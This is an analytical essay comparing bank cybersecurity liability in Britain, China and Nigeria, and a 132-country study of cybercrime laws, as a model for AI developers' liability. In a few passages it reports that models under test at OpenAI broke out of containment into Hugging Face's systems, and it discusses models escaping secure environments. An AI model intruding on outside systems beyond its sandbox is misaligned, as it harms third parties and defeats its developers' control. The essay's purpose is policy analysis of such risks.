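# Bank Cybersecurity Accountability as a Model for AI Developers' Security Liability

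## Punishing intruders and holding operators answerable for security

Cybersecurity accountability is an organisation's legal responsibility for how well it protects its computer systems. Several countries hold banks accountable through security rules, fines and duties to repay customers, and also have criminal laws that punish intruders. *Banking system stability* (Cumming, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that banks became more stable after countries passed cybercrime laws, and that the effect was stronger where those laws also held banks accountable for their security. This raises the question of whether companies that develop AI models should also be held accountable for weak defences.

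The question of AI developers' security liability concerns two kinds of failure. The first is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run and alter the model, possibly with none of the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025. The second is containment failure, in which a developer's own model acts on outside systems because the developer did not isolate it properly. OpenAI (2026) disclosed such a failure in July 2026, after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

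### Two legal tools

Cybercrime statutes criminalise unauthorised access, interference and computer fraud. Under the main American one, section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, maximum prison terms range from one year for simple trespass in a computer to life if intentional damage causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares legal analysis for Congress. Deterrence, the purpose of these laws, depends on the police finding the intruder. Cumming and colleagues note that detecting and attributing cyberattacks is uncertain. Victims can also sue under section 1030, but a claim for damages is worth little against a thief who is abroad, anonymous or penniless.

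Statutory accountability places a legal duty to maintain adequate security on the operator, the firm that runs the system and is responsible for defending it. An operator that fails in this duty faces penalties or payments. Operators are easy to identify and can usually pay. One law can both punish intruders and hold operators accountable. Cumming and colleagues give the example of China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017, which criminalises hacking and also requires companies to take substantial security measures or face fines or suspension of business. They also raise the possibility that criminal law on its own could backfire, because a bank that relies on it to deter intruders may spend less on its own defences. A legal duty on the bank counters this by attaching financial consequences to inadequate security.

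Criminal law applies more readily to the theft of model weights than to a containment failure. A person who steals weights commits a crime, and the developer is a victim who may also have been careless. A containment failure may involve no criminal at all. The model cannot go to prison, and its developer will ordinarily not have meant it to break into anything, so prosecutors would struggle to prove an offence that requires intent. Accountability for containment failures therefore depends mainly on the developer's own duties.

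### Rules, fines and compensation

Lawmakers can have a regulator set security rules and inspect firms for compliance before anything goes wrong. They can also let the regulator fine a firm that breaks the rules, and let courts order a firm to pay the people it has harmed, which is called operator liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes these options for AI developers, and the same options exist for banks.

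A firm can owe a fine for a missing safeguard that no intruder exploited, whereas a claim for compensation requires an injury. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, compares this to a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can ticket the driver, but no one has a claim. Fines can also supplement compensation where money is a poor remedy. Shavell's (2005) economic survey, *Liability for Accidents*, considers harms such as a death or the loss of an irreplaceable photo album. If injurers had to compensate victims only for their financial loss, they would have too little reason to be careful, and a fine paid to the state can add the missing incentive.

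Claims for compensation take two main forms. One is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, that the failure caused the harm, and that courts recognise that kind of harm. Courts judge the firm against what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same position. Choi explains that following industry practice does not protect a firm if the whole industry is lax, although courts would not expect it to adopt research findings that few people have yet put into practice. The need to show a recognised kind of harm can defeat a claim over a security breach, because American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. Choi notes that data breaches have become an exception.

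Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts reserve this rule for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues report that judges are reluctant to add more. After the Hugging Face breach, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argued for adding advanced AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that ordinary negligence is currently the only kind of liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

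European data protection law sits between the two. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a Bulgarian case about personal data exposed by hackers, that a successful intrusion is not enough to show that an organisation's security measures were inadequate, according to the law report by ICLR, a publisher of court decisions. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, according to eucrim's *ECJ*, a note on the judgment, and a person's fear that criminals will misuse the data can itself count as damage. Fault still matters, but the burden of proof has moved to the organisation, which helps claimants who cannot see inside its systems.

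### When a criminal stands between the lapse and the harm

A careless operator can argue that the thief did the damage. Lawyers call such a later act an intervening cause, and it may break the legal link between the operator's carelessness and the harm. Under the modern American approach, this depends on whether the operator could have foreseen the later act. Ramakrishnan cites a long-standing restatement of American tort law under which a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a burglary is a weak excuse for leaving a door unlocked, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. He also cites a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that a holder of anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Model weights with dangerous capabilities are a plausible next case, and Ramakrishnan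 argues that negligence law already covers a developer whose careless storage of them enables a thief to kill.

Other courts may be less willing to hold a company liable for someone else's crime. Foreseeability can be interpreted flexibly, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. The European court was firmer about hacking. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's (2023) summary of the ruling, an organisation cannot avoid paying just because a criminal broke in, but it is responsible only if its own breach of duty made the intrusion possible.

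After a containment failure, the developer might try the same defence by arguing that its model was the independent actor. Choi finds this argument weak. A firm that lets out a volatile system without proper controls is still responsible for doing so, even if it did not foresee exactly how the injury would happen, as long as it should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

Security rules that a legislature wrote for inspectors to enforce with fines can also make compensation easier to win in these lawsuits. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court counts the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness, so the claimant does not have to argue from scratch about what reasonable care required. The statute must have been meant to protect people like the claimant from that sort of harm. Some courts treat the breach as conclusive, while others treat it only as strong evidence.

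Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. A legislature can do so by creating a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) make the economic case for safe harbours in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. They argue that courts' mistakes make liability unpredictable, which discourages firms from useful activity, and that a clear standard set in advance can reduce that risk. In their model, meeting the standard should sometimes rule out liability altogether and sometimes only lower the penalty.

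Safe harbours vary in strength and reach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving AI developers either full protection from certain claims or a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the firm is not liable unless the claimant produces evidence to overturn that assumption. The basic version covers harm from users' misuse of a model, but not harm to outsiders from a model in internal use that escapes its secure environment.

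### Why firms underspend on security

The economic argument for operator liability is older than the current AI industry. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2004), in *Computer Security and Liability*, wrote that information security is a problem of economics more than of technology, and that liability places responsibility on those in the best position to fix it. The reasoning fits in one expression. A firm that looks only to its own costs chooses its security spending so as to minimise

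x + p(x)L

where x is the amount it spends on security, p(x) is the chance of a breach at that level of spending, and L is the loss the firm itself bears if a breach happens. The chance p(x) falls as x rises, but each further unit of spending reduces it by less than the one before. The firm therefore keeps spending until the last unit saves exactly one unit of expected loss. Past that point, more security costs the firm more than it saves.

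A breach also harms customers and third parties, so the total loss, H, is L plus their losses. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)H. Because H is larger than L, that level is higher than the one the firm picks for itself. The firm leaves other people's losses out of its calculation unless the law makes it count them.

Shavell shows that either version of compensation can correct this. Under strict liability, the firm has to pay for all the harm, so L equals H and the firm's calculation matches society's. Under negligence, suppose the court sets reasonable care at the socially best level of spending. A firm that spends less is liable for all of H, so its expected costs are higher than if it had complied. Spending more would not reduce its liability any further, so the firm spends exactly the required amount.

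The equivalence depends on what a court can find out. A court applying strict liability has to measure only the harm, but one applying negligence must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the firm took. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe. This makes negligence hard to apply to AI developers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, complain that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability. Negligence also does little to limit how often a firm engages in a risky activity. A careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so Shavell concludes that it will do too much of the activity. An AI developer, for example, might run hazardous tests of its models' hacking skills more often than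 it would if it had to pay for the harm whenever a model escaped.

Strict liability has its own weakness when the possible harm exceeds what a firm can pay from its assets and insurance. Beyond that limit the firm is judgment-proof, so L stops rising with H and the firm again spends too little on security. Negligence works somewhat better in Shavell's analysis, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing, and a firm whose assets are only moderately below H may still find that worth the cost. If its assets are far enough below H, the firm will spend too little under negligence as well.

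How much liability a firm should bear depends partly on whether victims could have protected themselves. Writers on liability often refer to the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply, and a post on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, applies the term to software makers. Shavell cautions that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. This is seldom true of bank security, because a customer who gives away a password can defeat the bank's precautions. Lam (2015) finds that when both the firm and its customers can take precautions, and one of them can take several kinds, the best policy can be to combine a security standard with liability for only part of the customers' loss. The case for limiting compensation is weaker when victims had no dealings with the firm and could have done little to protect themselves, as would be true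 of many victims of a stolen or escaped model.

Compensation can also be combined with safety regulation. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether the authorities or the firms know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. The chance of escaping suit is considerable in computer security. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a person's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose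 model it was.

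## What cybercrime statutes ask of banks in Britain, China and Nigeria

Cumming and colleagues write that cybercrime laws hold both criminals and banks accountable, which describes some statutes much better than others. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 places no security duty on banks or anyone else. China's Cybersecurity Law consists largely of duties on operators. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act 2015 mainly lists crimes, but it also places several duties specifically on financial institutions.

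### Britain: offences only

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* punishes people who interfere with computers and those who supply tools for doing so. Section 1 makes it a crime to make a computer perform any function in order to gain access to programs or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the intruder intends to commit another serious offence. Someone who intentionally or recklessly impairs a computer's operation faces up to ten years.

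In 2015, Parliament added a more serious offence for acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life if the act endangers people's lives or health or national security. Disrupting a supply of money counts as damage to human welfare, so an attack that stopped a country's bank payments could fall under this offence.

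The operator matters in the Act only as the person who can authorise access. Access is unauthorised if the intruder is not entitled to control access to the system and has no consent from someone who is. The offences do not require the intruder to defeat any security measure, so the Act protects a careless bank as much as a careful one. Weak controls could still make it harder to prove that the intruder knew the access was unauthorised. The Act imposes no duty to secure a system or report a breach, and it provides no compensation for customers. A British bank's security duties come from data protection law and from its financial supervisors.

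The same division applies to an AI developer. A thief who copies model weights commits the section 1 offence, because access under the Act includes copying data. A person who passes the weights on, believing that others will probably use them for hacking, may commit a further offence under section 3A, which covers supplying any program or electronic data for that purpose. A developer that loses the weights through carelessness has not supplied them and commits no offence.

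After a containment failure, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the developer knew the intrusion was unauthorised when they caused it. The ten-year offence covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but it still requires this knowledge. A developer that carelessly assumed its test environment was sealed would therefore probably escape conviction.

### China: duties on every network operator

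China's legislature adopted the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. The legislature amended it in October 2025, and the amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the amended text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

Article 23 requires all network operators to put named people in charge of security, take technical measures against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and use measures such as backups and encryption. The level of protection depends on an official five-level ranking, which runs from systems where a successful attack would harm only individuals and organisations to those where it would do exceptionally severe harm to national security. Under Article 27, operators must also have an emergency plan and report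 security incidents to the authorities.

Operators of critical information infrastructure have further duties. The law includes finance among the sectors covered, but leaves the State Council, China's cabinet, to define which systems qualify. These operators must run background checks on staff in key posts, keep disaster recovery backups and hold regular emergency drills. They must also test their security at least once a year and send the results to the authorities.

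The fines in Article 61 depend on how bad the consequences are:

| Situation | Fine on the operator (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Duty not met, ordinary operator | 10,000–50,000 |
| Duty not met, critical infrastructure | 50,000–100,000 |
| Refusal to correct the failure, or harm to cybersecurity, ordinary operator | 50,000–500,000 |
| Refusal to correct the failure, or harm to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure | 100,000–1,000,000 |
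| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000–2,000,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2,000,000–10,000,000 |

The managers and staff directly responsible can also face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan. Before the amendments, the maximum for a critical infrastructure operator was 1 million yuan (about US$143,000), according to the Library of Congress (2026), which is a tenth of the new maximum. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) adds that an authority may now impose a fine with its first warning, before the operator has refused to correct anything and before any harm has occurred.

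Even the new maximum, about US$1.4 million, is small for a large bank, and far below what customers and other banks could lose if its main systems failed. A bank that weighed only the fine against the cost of better security would still spend too little. The personal fines may be a stronger incentive, since 1 million yuan is a large sum for most managers.

Article 61 does not include the power of suspension that Cumming and colleagues mention. The power to suspend a business appears in articles on other breaches, such as selling network equipment without the required security certification or failing to check users' real identities. Under Article 61, a bank that neglects its general security duties faces a warning, an order to correct the problem and a fine.

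China's Cybersecurity Law penalizes intruders but leaves longer prison terms for hacking to the country's separate criminal law. Article 29 forbids breaking into networks, disrupting them and stealing data. If the conduct is not a crime, the penalties under Article 66 are up to 15 days' detention and fines of up to 1 million yuan. The law also bars offenders from key network posts for five years, or for life after a criminal conviction.

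Because Article 23 covers all network operators, a Chinese AI developer has the same basic duty as a bank to keep intruders out. The amendments added an article on AI that commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring, but it places no separate duty on developers. Article 29 might also cover a containment failure, because it forbids organisations to intrude into other networks and, unlike the British Act, does not expressly require knowledge. It is unclear whether the authorities would treat a model's unplanned intrusion as the company's own act.

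### Nigeria: duties written for banks

Nigeria's Act took effect on 15 May 2015. It creates offences of illegal access, interception and interference with data and systems, and imposes life imprisonment for accessing a computer for terrorism. A Council of Europe profile of Nigerian law reproduces the Act's definition of authorised access, which closely resembles Britain's and also depends on entitlement or consent.

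Unlike the British Act, the Nigerian Act also regulates how banks organise their security. Section 19, as reproduced in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online collection of national cyber laws, forbids a financial institution to let one employee both enter and authorise transactions. This is a standard defence against insider fraud, because a dishonest employee then needs an accomplice. A person who grants an employee more than one kind of access faces a fine of 1 million naira, seven years in prison or both. The Act therefore treats this failure of internal control as a crime even if nobody exploits it.

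Section 19 also requires financial institutions, as a duty to their customers, to put in place effective counter-fraud measures to safeguard sensitive information. The subsection sets no fine for a bank that fails to do so. In practice, enforcement depends on customers bringing claims, and the subsection requires them to prove negligence.

Section 37 gives customers a stronger remedy for unauthorised debits. If a customer complains in writing about a debit, the bank must show legal authority for it or reverse it within 72 hours. A bank that does neither commits an offence and must repay the money and pay a fine of 5 million naira.

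Nigeria amended its Cybercrimes Act in 2024. judy.legal's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) gives the amendment's official purpose as inserting words the drafters had accidentally left out, but some of the changes were substantial. The law firm Templars' *The Cyber Crimes (Prohibition, Prevention, Etc.) (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) highlights ten changes. The deadline for reporting a cyber threat fell from seven days to 72 hours, and reports now go to the relevant sector's response team or security centre. Banks must also obtain a customer's national identification number before issuing a payment card.

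Other amendments widened insider offences. Helping someone commit computer fraud, for example, was previously an offence only for employees of financial institutions, but is now an offence for employees of any public or private organisation. None of the ten changes extends the counter-fraud duty in section 19 beyond financial institutions. An employee of a Nigerian AI developer could therefore be guilty of one of these insider offences, while the developer itself would have no counter-fraud duty.

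### Who must prove negligence in Nigeria

After a security breach at a Nigerian bank, section 19 requires the customer to prove that the bank "could have done more to safeguard its information integrity", whereas European data protection law puts the burden of proof on the organisation. The Nigerian rule matches ordinary negligence law, but putting it in the Act makes it harder for a court to infer carelessness from the breach itself or to require the bank to explain what went wrong.

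A literal reading of the wording could help customers. Almost any bank could, in hindsight, have done more, and that is easier to prove than a failure to take reasonable care. But the subsection also uses the word "negligence", so a court would more likely apply the usual test of reasonable care. The customer would then need evidence about the bank's systems that only the bank holds.

The rule for unauthorised debits is much more favourable to the customer, who needs only to notify the bank. The bank must then produce its authority for the debit or return the money. A Nigerian customer can therefore recover stolen money more easily than compensation for stolen personal data. This matters for AI developers because people harmed by a stolen model would usually have no disputed account entry to point to and would have to prove what went wrong inside the company.

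Proof has also been an obstacle in disputes over cash machines. *Disruptive Technologies*, a guide by the Nigerian law firm ALP, describes Kume Bridget Ashiemar's claim against two banks whose machines, she alleged, had debited her account without dispensing cash. The Benue State High Court dismissed it because she had not proved that the machines failed to pay out. ALP notes that the burden passes to the bank once a customer has made out an initial case. The dispute concerned ordinary rules of evidence, not a security breach, but it illustrates how hard it can be for a customer to prove a fault in a bank's machine.

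Alade, Bella and colleagues (2025) report in *Fintech 2025* that the 2019 consumer protection regulations of Nigeria's Central Bank also require financial firms to compensate customers for losses caused by the firms' negligence. The Central Bank also issues the more detailed security rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, lists separate cybersecurity frameworks for banks and for other financial institutions, along with rules on mobile money and payment systems.

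According to Templars' *Cybersecurity Failures and Board Liability* (2026), banks' board executives can face penalties of at least 2 million naira (a little over US$1,000 at recent exchange rates) for breaches of the framework for banks, plus 50,000 naira for each further day of default. The initial penalty is modest, but it falls on identifiable executives and does not depend on a customer proving anything.

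### A levy that does not reward better security

The Act also charges certain businesses a levy on electronic transactions to pay for a national cybersecurity fund. The original text set the rate at "0.005" without explaining it clearly. In an article on TheNigerianLawyer, a legal news site, Imam blames this ambiguity for poor compliance. The 2024 amendment specified half a percent of transaction value. It also introduced a penalty of at least 2% of annual turnover for failure to pay, together with closure of the business or loss of its licence.

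The public soon objected to the levy. PLAC, a Nigerian policy organisation, attributes part of the anger to the speed and secrecy with which the amendment passed. On 6 May 2024 the Central Bank told financial institutions to start deducting the levy from transfers within two weeks. Campaigners threatened to sue, and the House of Representatives directed the Central Bank to withdraw the instruction. The Central Bank did so on 17 May, but the levy and its penalty remained law.

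The levy gives businesses no reason to spend more on security, because the amount they owe depends on the value of their transactions and not on the quality of their defences. The money might reduce cybercrime if the government used it well. A bank can lose its licence under the Act for not paying the levy, but there is no specific penalty for breaching the Act's counter-fraud duty.

The Council of Europe's *Cybercrime policies/strategies* says that Nigeria's National Security Adviser coordinates the law enforcement agencies under the Act, while the Attorney General oversees its legal framework. Officials have also used the Act against people who have little to do with computer security. Section 24 originally criminalised online messages that caused "annoyance" or "needless anxiety", and officials used it against journalists. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ordered Nigeria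 to change the section. The 2024 amendment narrowed it, but Templars cites reports that police still arrest journalists under it. Active use of such a statute may therefore be weak evidence that the authorities are making banks more secure.

### What the treaties require

Many national laws have similar offences because of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Articles 2 to 6 require parties to criminalise illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, and misuse of devices such as hacking tools and stolen passwords. The conduct must be intentional and "without right". Britain and Nigeria are parties to the convention, but China is not.

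Article 12 requires states to make companies liable for these offences, but only if someone in a leading position commits the offence for the company's benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allows someone working under the company's authority to do so. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative.

This provision does not cover a bank whose weak defences let in an outside thief, because the thief is not working for the bank or trying to benefit it. The same is true of an AI developer whose model weights are stolen by an outsider. Article 12 also fits containment failures badly, because it assumes that a natural person committed the offence. A country can therefore fully meet its obligations under these articles without requiring any bank or AI developer to maintain good security.

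The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime does not close this gap. It requires states to make companies liable for participating in the offences it covers, but not for failing to prevent attacks on themselves. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. States can sign it until 31 December 2026. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification and was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

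Of the three national laws, China's comes closest to both punishing intruders and holding banks accountable. Nigeria's does so for a few banking practices, but the Central Bank of Nigeria's rules contain most of the detail. The table compares the main provisions.

| | Britain: Computer Misuse Act 1990 | China: Cybersecurity Law | Nigeria: Cybercrimes Act 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offence** | Unauthorised access, impairment, supplying tools | Intrusion, disruption and data theft, with serious cases left to criminal law | Illegal access, interception and interference |
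| **Duty on the operator** | None | Security measures, emergency plans and incident reports | Separation of staff access, counter-fraud measures, incident reports and reversal of unauthorised debits |
| **Penalty for intruders** | Up to life in prison | Up to 15 days' detention and 1 million yuan, if not a crime | Up to life in prison |
| **Penalty for operators** | None | Up to 10 million yuan | Varies by duty; none stated in the counter-fraud subsection |
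| **Enforcement** | Police, prosecutors and criminal courts | Sector regulators for operators; police for intruders | Law enforcement agencies coordinated by the National Security Adviser |
| **Payment to victims** | None under the Act | None from Article 61 fines | Unauthorised debits repaid; after a breach, the customer must prove negligence |

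## The 132-country study of cybercrime laws and bank stability

In an article accepted by the *Journal of International Business Studies*, Cumming and colleagues tested whether banks become more stable after their country passes a cybercrime law. They took the year of each country's law from a UN Trade and Development database and combined it with the accounts of 20,050 commercial banks in 132 countries from 1990 to 2021. Two of their three stability measures rely on share prices, so those results cover only 645 listed banks in 79 countries.

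The study codes cybercrime law as a yes-or-no variable, so Britain's Computer Misuse Act and China's Cybersecurity Law have the same value, although only the Chinese law places security duties on banks. Cumming and colleagues mistakenly cite the British Act as an example of legislation that links cybercrime to security obligations. Many countries also legislate in stages, which a single enactment year describes poorly. According to the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013*, 134 countries had most of the Budapest Convention's offences in their national law by the end of 2025, and about a quarter of UN members had only some.

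### Three measures of stability

A bank's Z-score is the sum of its return on assets and its equity as a share of assets, divided by the standard deviation of its return on assets. It is how many standard deviations profits would have to fall to wipe out the bank's equity. For example, if a bank earns 1% on its assets, has equity equal to 11.5% of assets (the sample average), and its returns have a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points, its Z-score is 12.5 divided by 0.35, or about 36, which is also typical of the sample. The study calculates the standard deviation over only three years, so one unusual year can change a bank's score considerably.

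Marginal expected shortfall is the loss that a bank's shareholders can expect on the stock market's worst 5% of days. A high figure means that the bank's shares tend to fall with the market, so the bank adds to the risk of a wider crisis.

SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack after a long fall in the market. For example, suppose a bank has debts of 90 and shares worth 10, and needs capital equal to 8% of the two combined. If a crisis cut the value of its shares by 40%, it would have 6 left and need about 7.7 (8% of 96), a shortfall of 1.7. The study scales SRISK by the size of the country's economy.

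None of these figures measures security. A bank's Z-score can stay almost the same after a large theft of customer data, and it can fall sharply because of bad loans even when the bank's security is excellent. If cybercrime laws affect stability, they presumably do so by preventing some attacks or by changing how customers and banks behave.

### Comparing countries before and after a law

The study's basic regression has the form

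stability next year = a + b × law this year + controls + country effect + year effect + error

where b is the estimated effect of having a cybercrime law. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the year effect removes shocks that hit all of them at once. The controls include each bank's size, equity and costs, along with national income, deposit insurance and the rule of law.

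Countries passed their laws in different years, so those without a law can serve as a comparison for those that have just passed one. A simple regression also compares later adopters with countries that already have laws, which can distort the result if the earlier laws are still taking effect. Cumming and colleagues therefore built a separate dataset for each enactment, running from five years before to five years after, and left out comparison countries that already had a law. They then stacked these datasets and used a form of difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in bank stability in the adopting countries with the change in the others.

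A country might also pass a cybercrime law when its banks are improving anyway. The study addresses this by using neighbouring countries' laws as an instrument, meaning an outside influence on whether a country legislates. If a country legislates because its neighbours did, the health of its own banks did not determine the timing. The method works only if neighbours' laws have no other effect on those banks. That is doubtful, because Cumming and colleagues argue that a cyber incident in one country can spill over into others. A neighbour's law could therefore protect a country's banks directly, or endanger them if it drives attackers across the border.

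As a further check, the researchers gave each country a random enactment year and repeated the stacked analysis 1,000 times. The largest placebo estimate for the Z-score was 0.036, compared with 0.135 for the real dates. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check cannot rule out other changes in the same countries at about the same time as the laws.

### The size of the effect

The table gives the main estimates, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the law had no effect. A positive estimate means more stability when the measure is the Z-score, and a negative estimate means more stability for the other two measures.

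| Analysis | Z-score (logarithm) | Marginal expected shortfall | SRISK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic regression | 0.025 (0.008) | −0.026 (0.040) | −0.030 (0.047) |
| Stacked comparison | 0.135 (0.010) | −0.045 (0.033) | −0.029 (0.004) |
| Neighbours' laws as instrument | 0.098 (<0.001) | −0.045 (<0.001) | −0.058 (0.001) |
| Basic regression without US banks | 0.097 (<0.001) | −0.006 (0.004) | −0.036 (0.025) |
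| Stacked comparison without countries that reformed bank regulation within five years of the law | 0.048 (0.022) | −0.047 (0.006) | −0.016 (0.045) |

Cumming and colleagues report the basic result as a 0.69% increase in the stability of individual banks, which understates the effect. The regression uses the natural logarithm of the Z-score, so a coefficient of 0.025 means the Z-score increases by about 2.5%. They divided 0.025 by 3.579, the average of the logarithm, which does not give a percentage change in the Z-score. They interpret the stacked estimate correctly, as an increase of about 13.5%.

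A typical bank's Z-score would rise from 36 to about 37 on the basic estimate, a very small change, and to about 41 on the stacked one. American banks supply more than half of the observations in the basic regression, and leaving them out raises the estimate to 0.097, so the choice of sample explains at least some of the gap between the basic and stacked estimates.

The figures for the banking system are less consistent. The article's introduction reports a 25.58% improvement, while its results section reports 20.80%, which is the coefficient of −0.026 as a share of the average marginal expected shortfall. When the study excludes American banks, the coefficient shrinks to −0.006, or about 5% of the average. It should not change, because the number of observations for this measure stays at 6,307, which means the sample had no American banks to exclude. Either one of the two estimates is wrong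 or the regressions differ in a way that the article does not describe.

Cumming and colleagues also studied cyber incidents, using a University of Maryland database. They estimate that after a country adopted a cybercrime law, the number of incidents fell by roughly 12% (coefficient −0.129, p = 0.059) and financial losses fell by roughly 21% (coefficient −0.241, p = 0.045). The data cover attacks on all kinds of victims, not only banks. The results support the idea that the laws deter some crime, but the evidence is modest, and the analysis uses only 818 of the more than 4,000 country-year observations that 132 countries could supply over 32 years.

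### Funding and operational risk

Cumming and colleagues considered two ways less cybercrime could make banks more stable. Customers and lenders might be more willing to trust banks with their money, and banks' systems and procedures might fail less often. The researchers used path analysis, which splits an estimated effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not.

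Growth in deposits accounted for 15.72% of the law's effect on the Z-score, and the other three measures of funding accounted for about 2% each. Operational risk accounted for 20.54% to 24.89% of that effect, depending on how the study measured the risk. It accounted for less of the effect on the two market measures, in most cases under 10%. Even added together, the highest figures for funding and operational risk leave more than half of the effect on the Z-score unexplained.

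It is also unclear what the operational risk figures measure. The main text bases them on non-interest expenses, such as salaries and premises, while the appendix bases them on the assets that regulators count against operational risk. If the main text is right, a bank would appear less risky after cutting staff and riskier after hiring a security team.

### Fines for breaking data protection law

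The finding on accountability comes from a variable that Cumming and colleagues call the bank penalty. It is the logarithm of one plus the maximum fine for breaking a country's data protection law. They multiplied it by the cybercrime law variable to see whether cybercrime laws have a larger effect where fines are higher.

The variable measures only part of what accountability could mean. Data protection laws generally apply to all kinds of businesses, so the variable does not capture duties specific to banks, such as keeping payment systems running. It records the highest fine the law allows, whether or not a regulator has ever fined a bank, and it does not cover payments to victims. The result therefore concerns one type of statutory accountability and provides no evidence about operator liability.

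For the Z-score, the study's estimates give

effect of a cybercrime law = −0.020 + 0.103 × ln(1 + F)

where F is the maximum fine. The interaction coefficient of 0.103 is highly significant (p < 0.001). If the fine is zero, the second term disappears, because the logarithm of one is zero. The estimated effect of the law is then −0.020, with a p-value of 0.164. In other words, the study found no detectable benefit for individual banks from a cybercrime law in countries without a data protection fine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.048 to 0.008, so on the study's own standard errors any benefit is probably below 1%.

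Higher fines also had no detectable relationship with the Z-score without a cybercrime law (0.010, p = 0.707). Banks became more stable where countries had both higher fines and a cybercrime law. This fits the theory that fines stop banks from relying on criminal law in place of their own defences, but the study has no data on banks' security spending, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

The result is weaker for the wider banking system. At a fine of zero, the law's effect on marginal expected shortfall was −0.013 (p = 0.058), so the law may have helped somewhat even without fines. For SRISK, the interaction between the law and fines was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.087).

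The estimates cannot show how large a fine needs to be, because the article does not state the currency or unit of F. The unit matters because the formula adds one to F before taking the logarithm. If F is in dollars, a maximum fine of $1 million implies that a cybercrime law quadruples the Z-score, which is not believable. If F is in millions of dollars, the same fine implies an increase of about 5%, and the estimated effect turns positive once the maximum fine exceeds about $210,000.

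A separate test in the appendix gave the opposite result. Cumming and colleagues replaced the size of the fine with a yes-or-no variable for having any data protection law. The interaction was −0.133 (p < 0.001), so the cybercrime law's estimated effect on the Z-score was 0.053 without a data protection law and −0.080 with one. Laws on consumer protection and electronic transactions also had negative interactions, of about −0.09 each. Cumming and colleagues comment only that such laws can moderate the effect.

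Both results could be true. A data protection law with low fines might impose costs on banks without giving them much reason to improve, while one with high fines might do enough good to outweigh the costs. Testing this would require a regression that included both variables, and the article does not report one. The European Union also raised its maximum fines in every member state at once in 2018, so other changes at European banks in those years could look like an effect of the fines. A more direct test would compare countries whose cybercrime laws place security duties on banks with countries whose laws only punish intruders.

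### Where the effect is stronger, weaker or negative

Several other results fit deterrence theory, in which criminals respond to the likelihood and severity of punishment. The effect on the Z-score was stronger in countries with longer maximum prison sentences (an interaction of 0.123), more extradition treaties (0.071) and a stronger rule of law (0.167). All three have p-values of 0.001 or less.

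The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The estimates imply that a law with a maximum sentence of ten years raises the Z-score by about 76%, and that even a one-year maximum raises it by more than 40%. Since all the laws in the sample allow imprisonment, these figures are hard to reconcile with an average effect of 2.5%.

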